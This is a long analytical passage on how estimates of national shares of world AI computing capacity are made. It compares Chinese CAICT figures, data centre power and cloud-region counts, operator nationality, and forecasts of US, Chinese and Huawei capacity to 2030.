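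## Chinese official and industry figures

Estimates from outside China put its share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 5 to 15%, depending on whether they count clusters, sales or imports. Chinese sources give much higher figures. The best known comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, which put China's share of the world's "intelligent" computing capacity (servers with AI chips) at 39% and the United States' at 31%.

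The two numbers come from CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023) and describe 2022, but people still quote them as if they were current. In October 2025, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) used them as evidence of China's strength in AI computing, although newer CAICT figures published nine months earlier had put the United States ahead.

### From server shipments to FLOP/s

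CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) gives the fullest account of the method. CAICT divides capacity into three kinds. Basic or general capacity comes from ordinary servers, which run on CPUs. Intelligent capacity comes from GPUs and other AI chips, whether they train models or run them. Supercomputing capacity comes from machines for science and engineering. CAICT leaves out personal computers, phones and other small devices, and its total for China leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

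For the first two kinds, CAICT adds up six years of shipments, because it takes six years as the normal working life of a server:

$$C_c = \sum_{y=Y-5}^{Y} N_{c,y}\,v_y$$

Here $N_{c,y}$ is the number of servers shipped in country $c$ in year $y$, and $v_y$ is the average speed of a server that year. For the intelligent category, the 2021 edition used shipments of AI chips, and later editions use shipments of AI servers. For supercomputers, CAICT relies on information from manufacturers, the TOP500 and a Chinese list of 100 machines. It converts all figures to 32-bit speed.

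In 2022, for example, China's six-year total of 820,000 AI servers provided 178.5 exaFLOP/s, or about 218 trillion FLOP/s each. That is less than half the 32-bit speed of a server with eight H100s. The 20.9 million ordinary servers provided 120 exaFLOP/s, or about 5.7 trillion FLOP/s each. Supercomputers added 3.9 exaFLOP/s, bringing China's total to 302 exaFLOP/s, a third of CAICT's world total of 906.

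CAICT uses the same formula for the world as for China. It cites the TOP500 and two market research firms, IDC and Gartner, as sources for its chart of national shares, so it presumably calculates other countries' totals by applying the formula to those firms' shipment figures. If the firms record where servers are delivered, the results are close to hosted shares.

### The reported shares

The 2021 figures are from CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), and the 2023 figures are from CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025).

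| Year measured | All capacity: US | All capacity: China | Together | Intelligent: US | Intelligent: China | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 36% | 31% | 67% | 19% | 52% | 71% |
| 2021 | 34% | 33% | 67% | 28% | 45% | 73% |
| 2022 | 34% | 33% | 67% | 31% | 39% | 70% |
| 2023 | 41% | 31% | 72% | 43% | 33% | 76% |

None of these two-country shares is close to the 53% in the widely quoted claim. The claim's 71% appears in these figures only by coincidence, as the American and Chinese share of intelligent capacity in 2020 and as the combined share of the United States, China and Japan in all capacity in 2022. The top five countries must therefore have held more than 71% of all capacity in 2022.

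The United States overtook China in AI computing capacity in 2023, according to CAICT's figures. American capacity rose from about 140 to 376 exaFLOP/s in one year, while China's rose by 62% to 289 exaFLOP/s. CAICT said that the United States had pulled away.

Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave more recent figures at a computing conference in September 2026. He put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). Their combined share of 67% is the same as in CAICT's figures for 2020 to 2022, but the American part is far larger. Li doesn't explain which machines Wu counted, at what precision or on what date, so the 21% can't be added to CAICT's series with any confidence.

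China Daily's *World's top 10 countries in computing power* (2022) describes an index from Tsinghua University, IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that scores 15 economies on computing power, efficiency, applications and infrastructure. In the index's next edition, IDC's *全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023), the United States rose from 77 to 82 points and China from 70 to 71. The 15 scores don't add up to 100, so they don't show what share of the world's computing capacity the two countries hold. A country could also gain points by using its existing servers more widely.

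### The effect of old dates

CAICT's early figures were close to Western ones for the same period. CAICT put China's share of intelligent capacity at 45% in 2021, and Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters put China's share at about 40% at the start of 2022. The Western estimates of 5 to 15% are for 2025 and 2026, after American companies had bought most of the new AI chips.

More recent Chinese totals can be compared directly with estimates of world chip sales, but their units are confusing. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) cites an industry ministry figure of 788 exaFLOP/s for intelligent (AI) computing capacity at the end of June 2025. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (Global Times, 2025) gives only 90 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024, and China can't have multiplied its AI capacity almost ninefold in six months.

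The difference between 90 and 788 exaFLOP/s is most likely due to a change of precision. The 90 is part of a national total of 280 exaFLOP/s, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels as 32-bit. The 788 is consistent with figures from IDC and Inspur, which Gu (2025) reported in February 2025: an estimate of 725 exaFLOP/s for 2024 and a forecast of 1,037 for 2025. The GPU cluster survey treated IDC's figures as 16-bit speeds, and an H100 is about fifteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 32.

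CAICT converts every country's machines to 32 bits, so lower-precision figures do not explain the 39%. Dividing the lower-precision 788 exaFLOP/s by CAICT's 32-bit world total of 1,397 exaFLOP/s would wrongly give China 56% of the world's capacity.

If the newer Chinese totals are 16-bit speeds, dividing them by the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s gives China's capacity in H100-equivalents. The world totals in the table are the estimates from chip sales, and the June 2026 total is extrapolated from recent growth.

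| Date | China's intelligent capacity (exaFLOP/s) | China (millions of H100-equivalents) | World (millions) | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 417 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 26% |
| End of 2024 | 725 | 0.73 | 7 | 10% |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | 12 | 7% |
| End of 2025 (forecast) | 1,037 | 1.05 | 20 | 5% |
| June 2026 | 2,183 | 2.2 | 31 | 7% |

The figure of 417 is calculated from IDC and Inspur's growth rate of 74% for 2024. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said that intelligent capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026. The last row applies that rate, on the assumption that he meant the ministry's series. The share for 2023 is probably too high, because the sales estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 and some companies' early sales.

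Chinese counts of China's own capacity therefore give about the same shares as the Western estimates when the world total comes from chip sales. China's AI capacity grew quickly in 2024, but the world's grew more than fourfold, which is the main reason shares of 39% for 2022 and 5 to 10% for 2025 can both be roughly right.

The same comparison is evidence that outsiders do not greatly undercount China's computing capacity. IDC and Inspur's forecast for the end of 2025 equals 1.05 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies is 1.1 million before adding smuggled chips. Both figures could still miss hardware that its owners want to hide.

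Undercounting is a more serious problem for the survey of clusters. In *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, Liao (2026) quotes the National Energy Administration as saying that China had built 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips each by the end of 2025. Together, they would contain at least 420,000 chips. At the average speed of the chips that Chinese customers officially bought, that many chips would equal about 155,000 H100s, compared with 110,000 in the whole Chinese part of the survey that spring. But the survey's researchers never claimed to have found more than a fifth of the world's capacity.

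### Counting servers instead of chips

Differences in date explain at most part of the gap. For the end of 2023, CAICT gives China 33% of intelligent capacity, while the calculation above gives at most 26%. One likely reason is that CAICT multiplies numbers of servers by average speeds, even though an AI server can hold anything from one small chip to eight of the fastest.

CAICT's figures for 2023 show roughly how fast it assumed new AI servers were. Chinese buyers took 330,000 AI servers that year, and China's intelligent capacity rose by 111 exaFLOP/s, or about 336 trillion FLOP/s per server if the capacity lost to retired machines was negligible. CAICT quotes an estimate of 1.18 million AI servers shipped worldwide. The same calculation gives about 368 trillion FLOP/s for each of the 850,000 that went to other countries, so CAICT seems to have assumed that new servers in China were about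 nine-tenths as fast as new servers elsewhere.

Prices suggest a wider difference. China's market for servers with AI chips was worth $9.4 billion in 2023, out of $47 billion worldwide. That is about $28,500 per server in China and $44,200 elsewhere. If speed were proportional to price, China's share at the end of 2023 would fall from 33% to about 30%. This check is rough, since the market figures may not cover quite the same machines as the shipments, but it suggests the method had a fairly small effect in 2023.

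The effect could be much larger now that many Chinese servers use Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips and many foreign ones use its Blackwell chips. An estimate that assumed similar speeds for both would be badly wrong. It is unknown whether Wu's 21% relies on such averages.

CAICT's count also covers a wider range of chips. CAICT counted 1.14 million AI servers in China at the end of 2023. If each held eight chips, there would be about 9 million chips in total, three times as many as Chinese customers bought from 2022 to 2025 according to the sales estimates. Most of these servers must therefore have held only a few chips each, or older and smaller models that the sales estimates omit. CAICT also counts any centre with 500 or more AI chips as an intelligent computing centre, and China had 60 of them by the end of 2023. The survey of clusters probably left out the smallest.

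Western sales estimates include only a few of the more than 40 Chinese companies that CAICT counts as AI chip developers. The omitted companies matter less than their number suggests, because servers with GPUs, mostly Nvidia's at the time, made up 92% of China's AI server market by value in 2023.

Domestic chips have become much more important since then. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Even if each chip matched an H100, a generous assumption, the cluster would equal 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Western estimates would have to omit ten clusters of this size to understate China's share by five percentage points.

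### Ordinary servers

CAICT's headline total includes ordinary servers, which lowered China's share in every year from 2020 to 2023. In 2022, CAICT put China's share at 39% of intelligent capacity but only 27% of basic capacity, so adding the ordinary servers brought its overall share down to 33%.

By 2026 the effect had probably changed direction, because China's share of AI chips had fallen below its share of ordinary servers. This could explain part of Wu's 21%. Suppose China has 10% of AI capacity and the United States 72%, as in the estimates from customs records, and that their shares of ordinary servers are still the 28% and 36% that CAICT gave for 2023. If ordinary servers make up a fraction $w$ of all capacity, Wu's figure for China requires

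$$28w + 10(1-w) = 21, \qquad w \approx 0.61$$

For the American share to be 46%, ordinary servers would have to make up an even higher fraction of world capacity, 72%. CAICT put them at only 36% in 2023 and expected AI servers to exceed 90% by 2030. At 36%, China's share would be about 16% and the American share about 59%. Ordinary servers could therefore account for about half of the gap between 10% and Wu's 21%.

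### Idle capacity

Reports of half-empty Chinese data centres suggest another explanation, which is that CAICT counts machines nobody uses. Equipment filled 58% of the rack space in Chinese data centres in 2022 and nearly 60% in 2023, according to CAICT's report and its previous edition. The rate was about 63% in June 2024 at the eight hubs of a national programme to build more capacity in western China.

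These rates measure empty rack space, though, which doesn't affect a count of shipped servers. They also don't show how many hours the installed chips are in use. Even if many Chinese machines sit idle, that alone would not create a gap with the Western estimates, which count installed or delivered chips, used or not.

Servers that buyers have received but not installed are a more plausible problem. CAICT also publishes a lower total for China, called infrastructure capacity, which comes from the industry ministry and covers data centres and computing centres. According to a footnote in CAICT's *中国综合算力评价白皮书（2023年）* (2023), it includes all three kinds of capacity. This total was 230 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits in 2023, compared with 435 from the shipment formula.

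Some of the missing 205 exaFLOP/s may be in company offices, and the ministry may convert speeds differently. If all of it was instead in uninstalled servers, and every other country had installed everything it bought, China's share of all capacity would have been 230 out of 1,192 exaFLOP/s, or 19%, instead of 31%. This is an extreme case, and the documents contain no direct evidence for it.

Chinese institutions acknowledge that capacity is not always well used. CAICT estimates that new facilities take one to three years to reach their full effect. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) reports that the government is also building a national platform to pool computing resources across regions. Such a platform would be of little use if every region's machines were already busy.

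### The case for the Chinese figures

CAICT applies one formula to every country and takes much of its data from foreign research firms that have no obvious reason to overstate China's share. Its estimate of China's share of intelligent capacity also fell steadily, from 52% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, which suggests that it isn't simply trying to report a high number.

The broad Chinese definition suits some questions better than the Western ones do. Ordinary servers run payments, logistics and government services, so a measure of a country's digital economy should include them. Small AI servers are poorly suited to training a large model, but once a model is trained, many separate servers can answer users' requests at the same time. A director at China Telecom's research institute expects this kind of work to make up 80% of China's computing market by 2029, according to Li, and Chinese users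 were already processing 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026.

Chinese commentators also say that domestic hardware is improving. Huanqiu's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025) argues that it has gone from merely usable to good, citing a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips to work like one computer. Linking many slower chips can make up for some of the weakness of each, but neither CAICT's server averages nor a count in H100-equivalents would capture this advantage.

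## Data centre power and the countries ranked third to fifth

Power is one of the few things outsiders can find out about most large data centres, because a company that keeps its chip orders secret still can't easily hide a substation, a cooling plant or an application for a grid connection. The World Bank says direct data are scarce because companies guard details of their hardware and governments treat those details as a security matter. Data centre power also covers every kind of server, as the Chinese totals do.

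### What a megawatt measures

Power capacity, in megawatts, is the most that a site can draw at any moment. Electricity use, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy it consumes over a period, usually a year. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours. Their total capacity is larger, because operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

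Neither unit measures how much computation the electricity supports. Based on CAICT's figures, the average ordinary server in China had a capacity of 5.7 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision in 2022. Assuming such a server draws half a kilowatt, a megawatt can power 2,000 of them. The same megawatt can power 98 servers with eight H100s each.

| One megawatt of | Speed at 32 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Speed at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) |
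| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary servers | 11 | 11, if they run no faster at 16 bits |
| H100 servers | 53 | 775 |

The H100 servers are about five times as fast for 32-bit calculations and nearly 70 times as fast for 16-bit ones. Newer chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's estimate of 600,000 TPU v7 chips per gigawatt implies 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 780 for H100s. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, so a megawatt of new chips does roughly four to five times as much work as a megawatt of five-year-old ones.

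Cooling also distorts the comparison, though much less. The most efficient large sites use 1.1 to 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, while older sites use 1.5 to 1.7. Moving a country's computers from the most efficient sites to older ones could raise its data centre electricity use by about 40% without adding any computing capacity.

Floor space is a worse guide to computing capacity than power is. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, so two halls of the same size can have very different computing capacities.

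### Shares of electricity and power capacity

According to the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the United States used 45% of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%. The American share is consistent with the IEA's forecast, reprinted by REGlobal, that American consumption would grow by about 240 TWh, or 130%, by 2030. That implies a starting point of about 185 TWh, or 44% of the 415 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2024. By early 2026 the United States also had about half of the world's installed data centre capacity.

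The United States and China together had 70% on the IEA's figures, not 53%. The IEA estimates power use with a model that starts from server shipments rather than electricity meter readings, so its figures share some of the weaknesses of estimates based on sales.

E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports a much lower count for China. It cites figures from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, showing that data centres used 256 TWh in the United States and 74.4 TWh in China in 2025. It puts the world total at nearly 2% of all electricity, or roughly 600 TWh. The two countries' combined share would then be about 53 to 56%. The match with the widely quoted 53% is probably a coincidence, since the world total is rough.

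China's National Energy Administration put the electricity use of the country's computing centres much higher, at 170 TWh in 2025, according to the article by Liao that also gave the agency's count of large clusters. Estimates of China's electricity use therefore differ by a factor of more than two, and its share of the world total could be anywhere from about 12% to about a third. The agencies may define "data centre" differently. With estimates this far apart, electricity use doesn't establish how much computing capacity China has.

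The IEA's projections imply that AI-focused data centres used only about a third of all data centre electricity in 2025, even though the IEA reports that their consumption grew by 50% that year. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) says that the IEA's country data don't allow a separate estimate for AI. That indicator also divides each country's data centre use by its total electricity demand, so a small country with a few big sites can score high with a tiny share of the world's capacity.

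Europe's share of AI capacity is much smaller than its share of general capacity. Europe used 15% of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, but the European Union had about 5% of the total 16-bit speed in the survey of GPU clusters in March 2025. The figure for Europe also includes non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

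The World Bank measures the capacity of colocation sites, where customers install their own hardware, directly in megawatts, using data from the research firm TeleGeography. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of this capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. The United States had 39% of the megawatts but only 26% of the sites, so its average site had about 1.8 times the capacity of the average site elsewhere.

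China is in the upper-middle-income group, so its share can't exceed 18%, and the combined US and Chinese share is between 39% and 57%. This measure could also produce 53%. However, it leaves out the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves, which hold a large part of the world's AI chips. Including them would probably raise high-income countries' share.

### The count of 32 countries

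Many reports say that only 32 countries host AI data centres. University of Oxford researchers got this figure by counting cloud regions, the hubs from which large providers rent out hardware.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published the first version in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every region. For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the V100, A100 and H100, and the A800 and H800 made for China. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. Of these, 101 regions, spread across 30 countries and territories, offered at least one of the chips.

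China had 27 of the 101 regions and the United States had 22, together 49%. The United States led in regions with better chips. It had 18 regions with the A100, compared with China's nine, and eight of the nine regions with the H100, with the other in the Netherlands. Most of the Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017.

The later version covers nine providers as of the end of 2024, adding Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running them. The New York Times, in an article that NZ Herald reprinted, put the number of countries at 32, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeated that figure. The counts may differ because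 the first census listed Hong Kong separately from China.

The article also stated that the United States, China and the European Union host more than half of the world's "most powerful data centres". This matches the count of regions, in which the United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27, together 57% of the 132. But a region was listed if customers could rent any AI chips there, regardless of how powerful it was.

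The method can't measure how many chips a region holds. Cloud companies treat those numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would give any. The interviewees agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of regions is likely to understate the American share. The first census also left out Google's TPUs.

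The number of regions with AI chips is only a loose guide to a country's computing capacity. China's number fell from 27 to 22 between the two counts, although Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips in 2024. Differences in method between the counts may explain some of the fall.

The count also covers only public clouds, so it leaves out government supercomputers and clusters that companies such as Meta and xAI build for their own use. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), but the count excludes it. A cloud region with a few dozen V100s would add one to Japan's total. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating a general cloud region as a large cluster of AI chips.

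Similarly, "more than 150 countries have nothing" means that nine particular companies offered no AI chips there. Argentina, for example, had one region with V100s in 2023, but in the later count Brazil was the only South American country with any AI region. Argentina still had a very small amount of capacity, because the National University of Córdoba was running an AI computing hub of ageing chips in a converted room, according to the article.

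The OECD has since refined the approach by collecting the data automatically and using availability zones, which are smaller than regions. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* defends the approach as cheap, transparent and based on public information, and says that the nine providers account for over 70% of spending on public clouds. The OECD rates each zone by the best chip on offer, so a zone with a handful of A100s gets the same top rating as one with thousands of B300s.

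### Who comes third, fourth and fifth

The widely quoted five-country share of 71% apparently includes Germany, Japan and France, which ranked third to fifth on the TOP500 by number of machines in November 2023. Other measures put other countries in those places.

| Measure | First and second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOP500 machines, November 2023 | United States, China | Germany | Japan | France |
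| TOP500 speed, top ten machines only, 2026 | United States, China | Italy | Germany | Japan |
| Data centre electricity, 2024 | United States, China | Europe, counted as one region | – | – |
| All cloud regions, October 2023 | China, United States | Australia, India and Japan (tied) | – | – |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | China, United States | Singapore | Japan and South Korea (tied) | – |
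| Cloud regions with A100s, October 2023 | United States, China | Japan | Ireland, Netherlands, Singapore and United Kingdom (tied) | – |
| Existing and planned clusters, TRG Datacenters, 2025 | United States, United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | South Korea | France |

Japan ranks high on most of these lists. Germany and France rank high mainly on those that count public supercomputers, but companies now own most AI capacity.

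Little of this public strength appears in the cloud census. In October 2023, two of Germany's five cloud regions and one of France's four offered GPUs, compared with five of Singapore's six and four of South Korea's five. Singapore's position owes much to American and Chinese companies, which build data centres there and in Malaysia to serve customers across Asia. Malaysia's recent chip imports suggest that it may now rank near the top as well.

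The survey of GPU clusters gives more support to the original three countries. In the Federal Reserve's chart data for July 2025, Germany, Japan and France are listed next after the United States and China. Together they had only about 3.5% of the total, however, and the data combine many other countries into one group. With shares this small, a single new site can change the order.

The cloud counts are just as sensitive. In the first census, five regions were enough for third place and four for fourth. India had three at the time. By the end of 2024 it had at least five and Japan had at least four, according to the Oxford data in the NZ Herald article. The countries listed third to fifth are probably the least reliable part of any claim about the top five, even when the combined share is roughly right.

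### Announced and running capacity in the Gulf

Planned sites change the ranking most, and the Gulf states have the most ambitious plans for their size. The first Oxford census found eight cloud regions in Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Only one, in Saudi Arabia, offered any of the five Nvidia chips, and its best was the V100.

In May 2025 President Trump signed deals that gave Saudi Arabia and the UAE more access to American chips. By early 2026 developers had planned almost 10 gigawatts of data centres across the Middle East. The gigawatt-scale projects alone came to about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centres.

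At 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the planned 10 gigawatts would hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of all the AI computing power that chip sellers had delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. The UAE ranks above China in TRG's list because TRG counted those plans as capacity.

Such a project could shrink or stall for several reasons. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs about $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, so 10 gigawatts would cost $400 to $500 billion. In many places a grid connection takes five to ten years, and a new gas turbine can take about five. The chips need American export licences. The IEA adds that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones and that the conflict in the Middle East could influence where companies build.

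Some announced sites do open quickly. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. One completed gigawatt of new chips would very likely put the UAE or Saudi Arabia in the top five, but it would be under 3% of the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents the world should have by the end of 2026.

It makes sense to report running capacity, sites under construction and announcements separately. A ranking by running capacity could be compared with the TOP500 or the cluster survey. Adding all three together mixes existing capacity with forecasts, and favours the governments and developers that make the largest announcements.

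### Whose companies run the data centres

A country can host a data centre that a foreign company runs. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* reviews 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. In 2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. They then checked the sources by hand and recorded who operated each project. They found projects in 123 countries.

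| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operators in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up nearly half of the total value because they were about 2.7 times as expensive as the average project. Other foreign operators added almost nothing, so foreign companies ran projects worth at least 48% of the total. This share could be considerably higher, since projects with no identified operator made up more than a third of the value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value was about three-quarters.

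These percentages are rough. Many projects lack published financial details, planned spending counts the same as finished buildings, and a search for "sovereign" projects may favour those with government backing. The researchers also count companies that provide cloud services as operators, along with those that run the building. They believe they have underestimated Chinese companies' role because information about it is scarce.

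The Oxford data show the same pattern. American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, including 63 (59%) of those outside the United States. Chinese companies ran 39, including 19 outside China. The United States and China hosted 36% of the regions, but their companies ran 95%.

However, the 95% figure results partly from the census's method. Six of the nine companies in the census are American or Chinese, and the other three, which are small, ran the remaining six regions. A local provider in India or South Korea could not appear. The claim that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI should therefore include a caveat about which companies were eligible.

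The data centres that American companies run abroad also help to reconcile two of the earlier estimates. Customs records suggest that 72% of AI computing power is in the United States and 18% is in countries other than the United States and China. If American companies run about half of that 18%, they have around 81% in total, which fits the ownership estimate of at least 78%.

The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because American and Chinese law both require companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. Among the countries in the review, American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were in eight. Five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. But India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had over $10 billion in projects with no identified American or Chinese operator.

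Counting capacity by the operator's home country would change third to fifth place again. Much of the capacity hosted in Singapore and the Gulf states would count as American or Chinese. The only other operators in the Oxford census are OVHcloud from France, Hetzner from Germany and Exoscale from Switzerland, so France and Germany would return to the top five and Switzerland would join them. The five-country share would be 100%, because the census includes companies from only five countries.

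## Forecasts of national shares to 2028 and 2030

Two forecasts made in September 2026 are hard to reconcile. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028 and China 15%. Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer who estimates that China now has 21% and the United States 46%, said that China would reach 30% by 2030. Neither explained what he was counting, but if both meant the same kind of capacity and both are right, the US share will have to fall from 80% in 2028 to at most 70% in 2030.

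### What the two forecasts count

Bessent's forecast has stayed at about 80%, but he has given different figures for the starting share. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that in April he cited unnamed studies forecasting an American share of "70 or 80%" within a few years, and said the share had been "in the 30s" and was now "in the 50s". On 1 September he put the 2025 share at about 60%, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. A week later he put it at 50%, the agency reported in *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

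Bessent's starting share of 50% is close to the American share of data centre capacity, which was about half in early 2026. His forecast of 80% is closer to the estimates for AI chips, of which the United States hosts about 72% and American companies own at least 78%. He may have used one kind of measure for the starting share and another for the forecast, which would greatly exaggerate the American gain.

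Wu's current shares also look like shares of data centre capacity. McKinsey, a consulting firm, estimates that in 2025 the United States had 36 gigawatts of installed capacity, China 20 and the world 83. That gives the United States 43% and China 24%, and their combined share of about 67% matches Wu's total. The match is only suggestive, because a count of FLOP/s that included ordinary servers could give similar figures.

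Li does not explain how the 30% was calculated, but the same article quotes forecasts of Chinese demand. China Telecom's research institute expects China's annual token use to grow from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030. The institute describes this as nearly tenfold growth a year, but a 350-fold rise over four years is only about 4.3-fold a year. Demand on this scale would give Chinese companies a strong reason to add computing capacity, but the number of chips they can make or buy would limit how much they could add.

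### How fast a share can move

Suppose a country holds a share $S$ of the world's stock, and the stock then multiplies by $g$. For every unit of old capacity, the world adds $g-1$ new units. If the country takes a fraction $f$ of these additions, and nobody retires any machines, its new share is

$$S' = \frac{S + (g-1)f}{g}$$

The United States had about 72% of AI computing power in mid-2026 and took 78% of the additions in the first half of that year. If the world's stock triples and the American fraction stays the same, the new share is

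$$\frac{72 + 2 \times 78}{3} = 76\%$$

The formula can also be written as

$$S' = f - \frac{f - S}{g}$$

The gap between a country's share and its fraction of the additions, $f$, therefore shrinks by a factor of $g$, so a country that starts below $f$ can get close to it but never reach it. The United States would need more than 80% of the additions to reach a share of 80%, and China would need more than 30% to reach 30%. Retirements can raise a country's share to $f$ or higher, but only if other countries scrap a larger proportion of their stock than it does. If every country scraps the same proportion, shares move towards $f$ faster.

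Solving for $f$ gives the fraction of additions that a forecast needs:

$$f = S' + \frac{S' - S}{g-1}$$

| Forecast | Starting share | Stock doubles | Stock triples | Stock grows fivefold | Stock grows tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 80% | 72% | 88% | 84% | 82% | 81% |
| United States, 80% | 60% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| United States, 80% | 50% | impossible | 95% | 88% | 83% |
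| China, 30% | 21% | 39% | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| China, 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

When the stock grows quickly, a country's starting share has little effect on its later share, because new machines soon outnumber the old ones. This applies to AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Nvidia's shipments will grow about 2.1-fold a year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If total shipments by all sellers grow at that rate from about 33 million in 2026, the world's stock will rise from about 31 million in mid-2026 to about 265 million at the end of 2028, so $g$ is about 8.5.

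With that growth, the United States would need about 81% of the additions to reach an 80% share. If it keeps taking 78%, it will have about 77% at the end of 2028. Bessent's forecast for AI chips is therefore only slightly above what the recent trend would produce. Wu's forecast depends on how many chips China can make or get from abroad.

### Huawei's output

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

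The supply of memory limits how many AI chips can be made. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for 2026 groups Huawei's chips by the source of their memory.

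| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, with the help of HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, starting from forecasts for CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT is forecast to start 100,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as rival Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more. It also assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

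More memory would not be enough to close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the first ratio falls to 11 and the second rises to 9:

$$73 \times 2.7 \approx 200, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that used only Chinese HBM would therefore shrink from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

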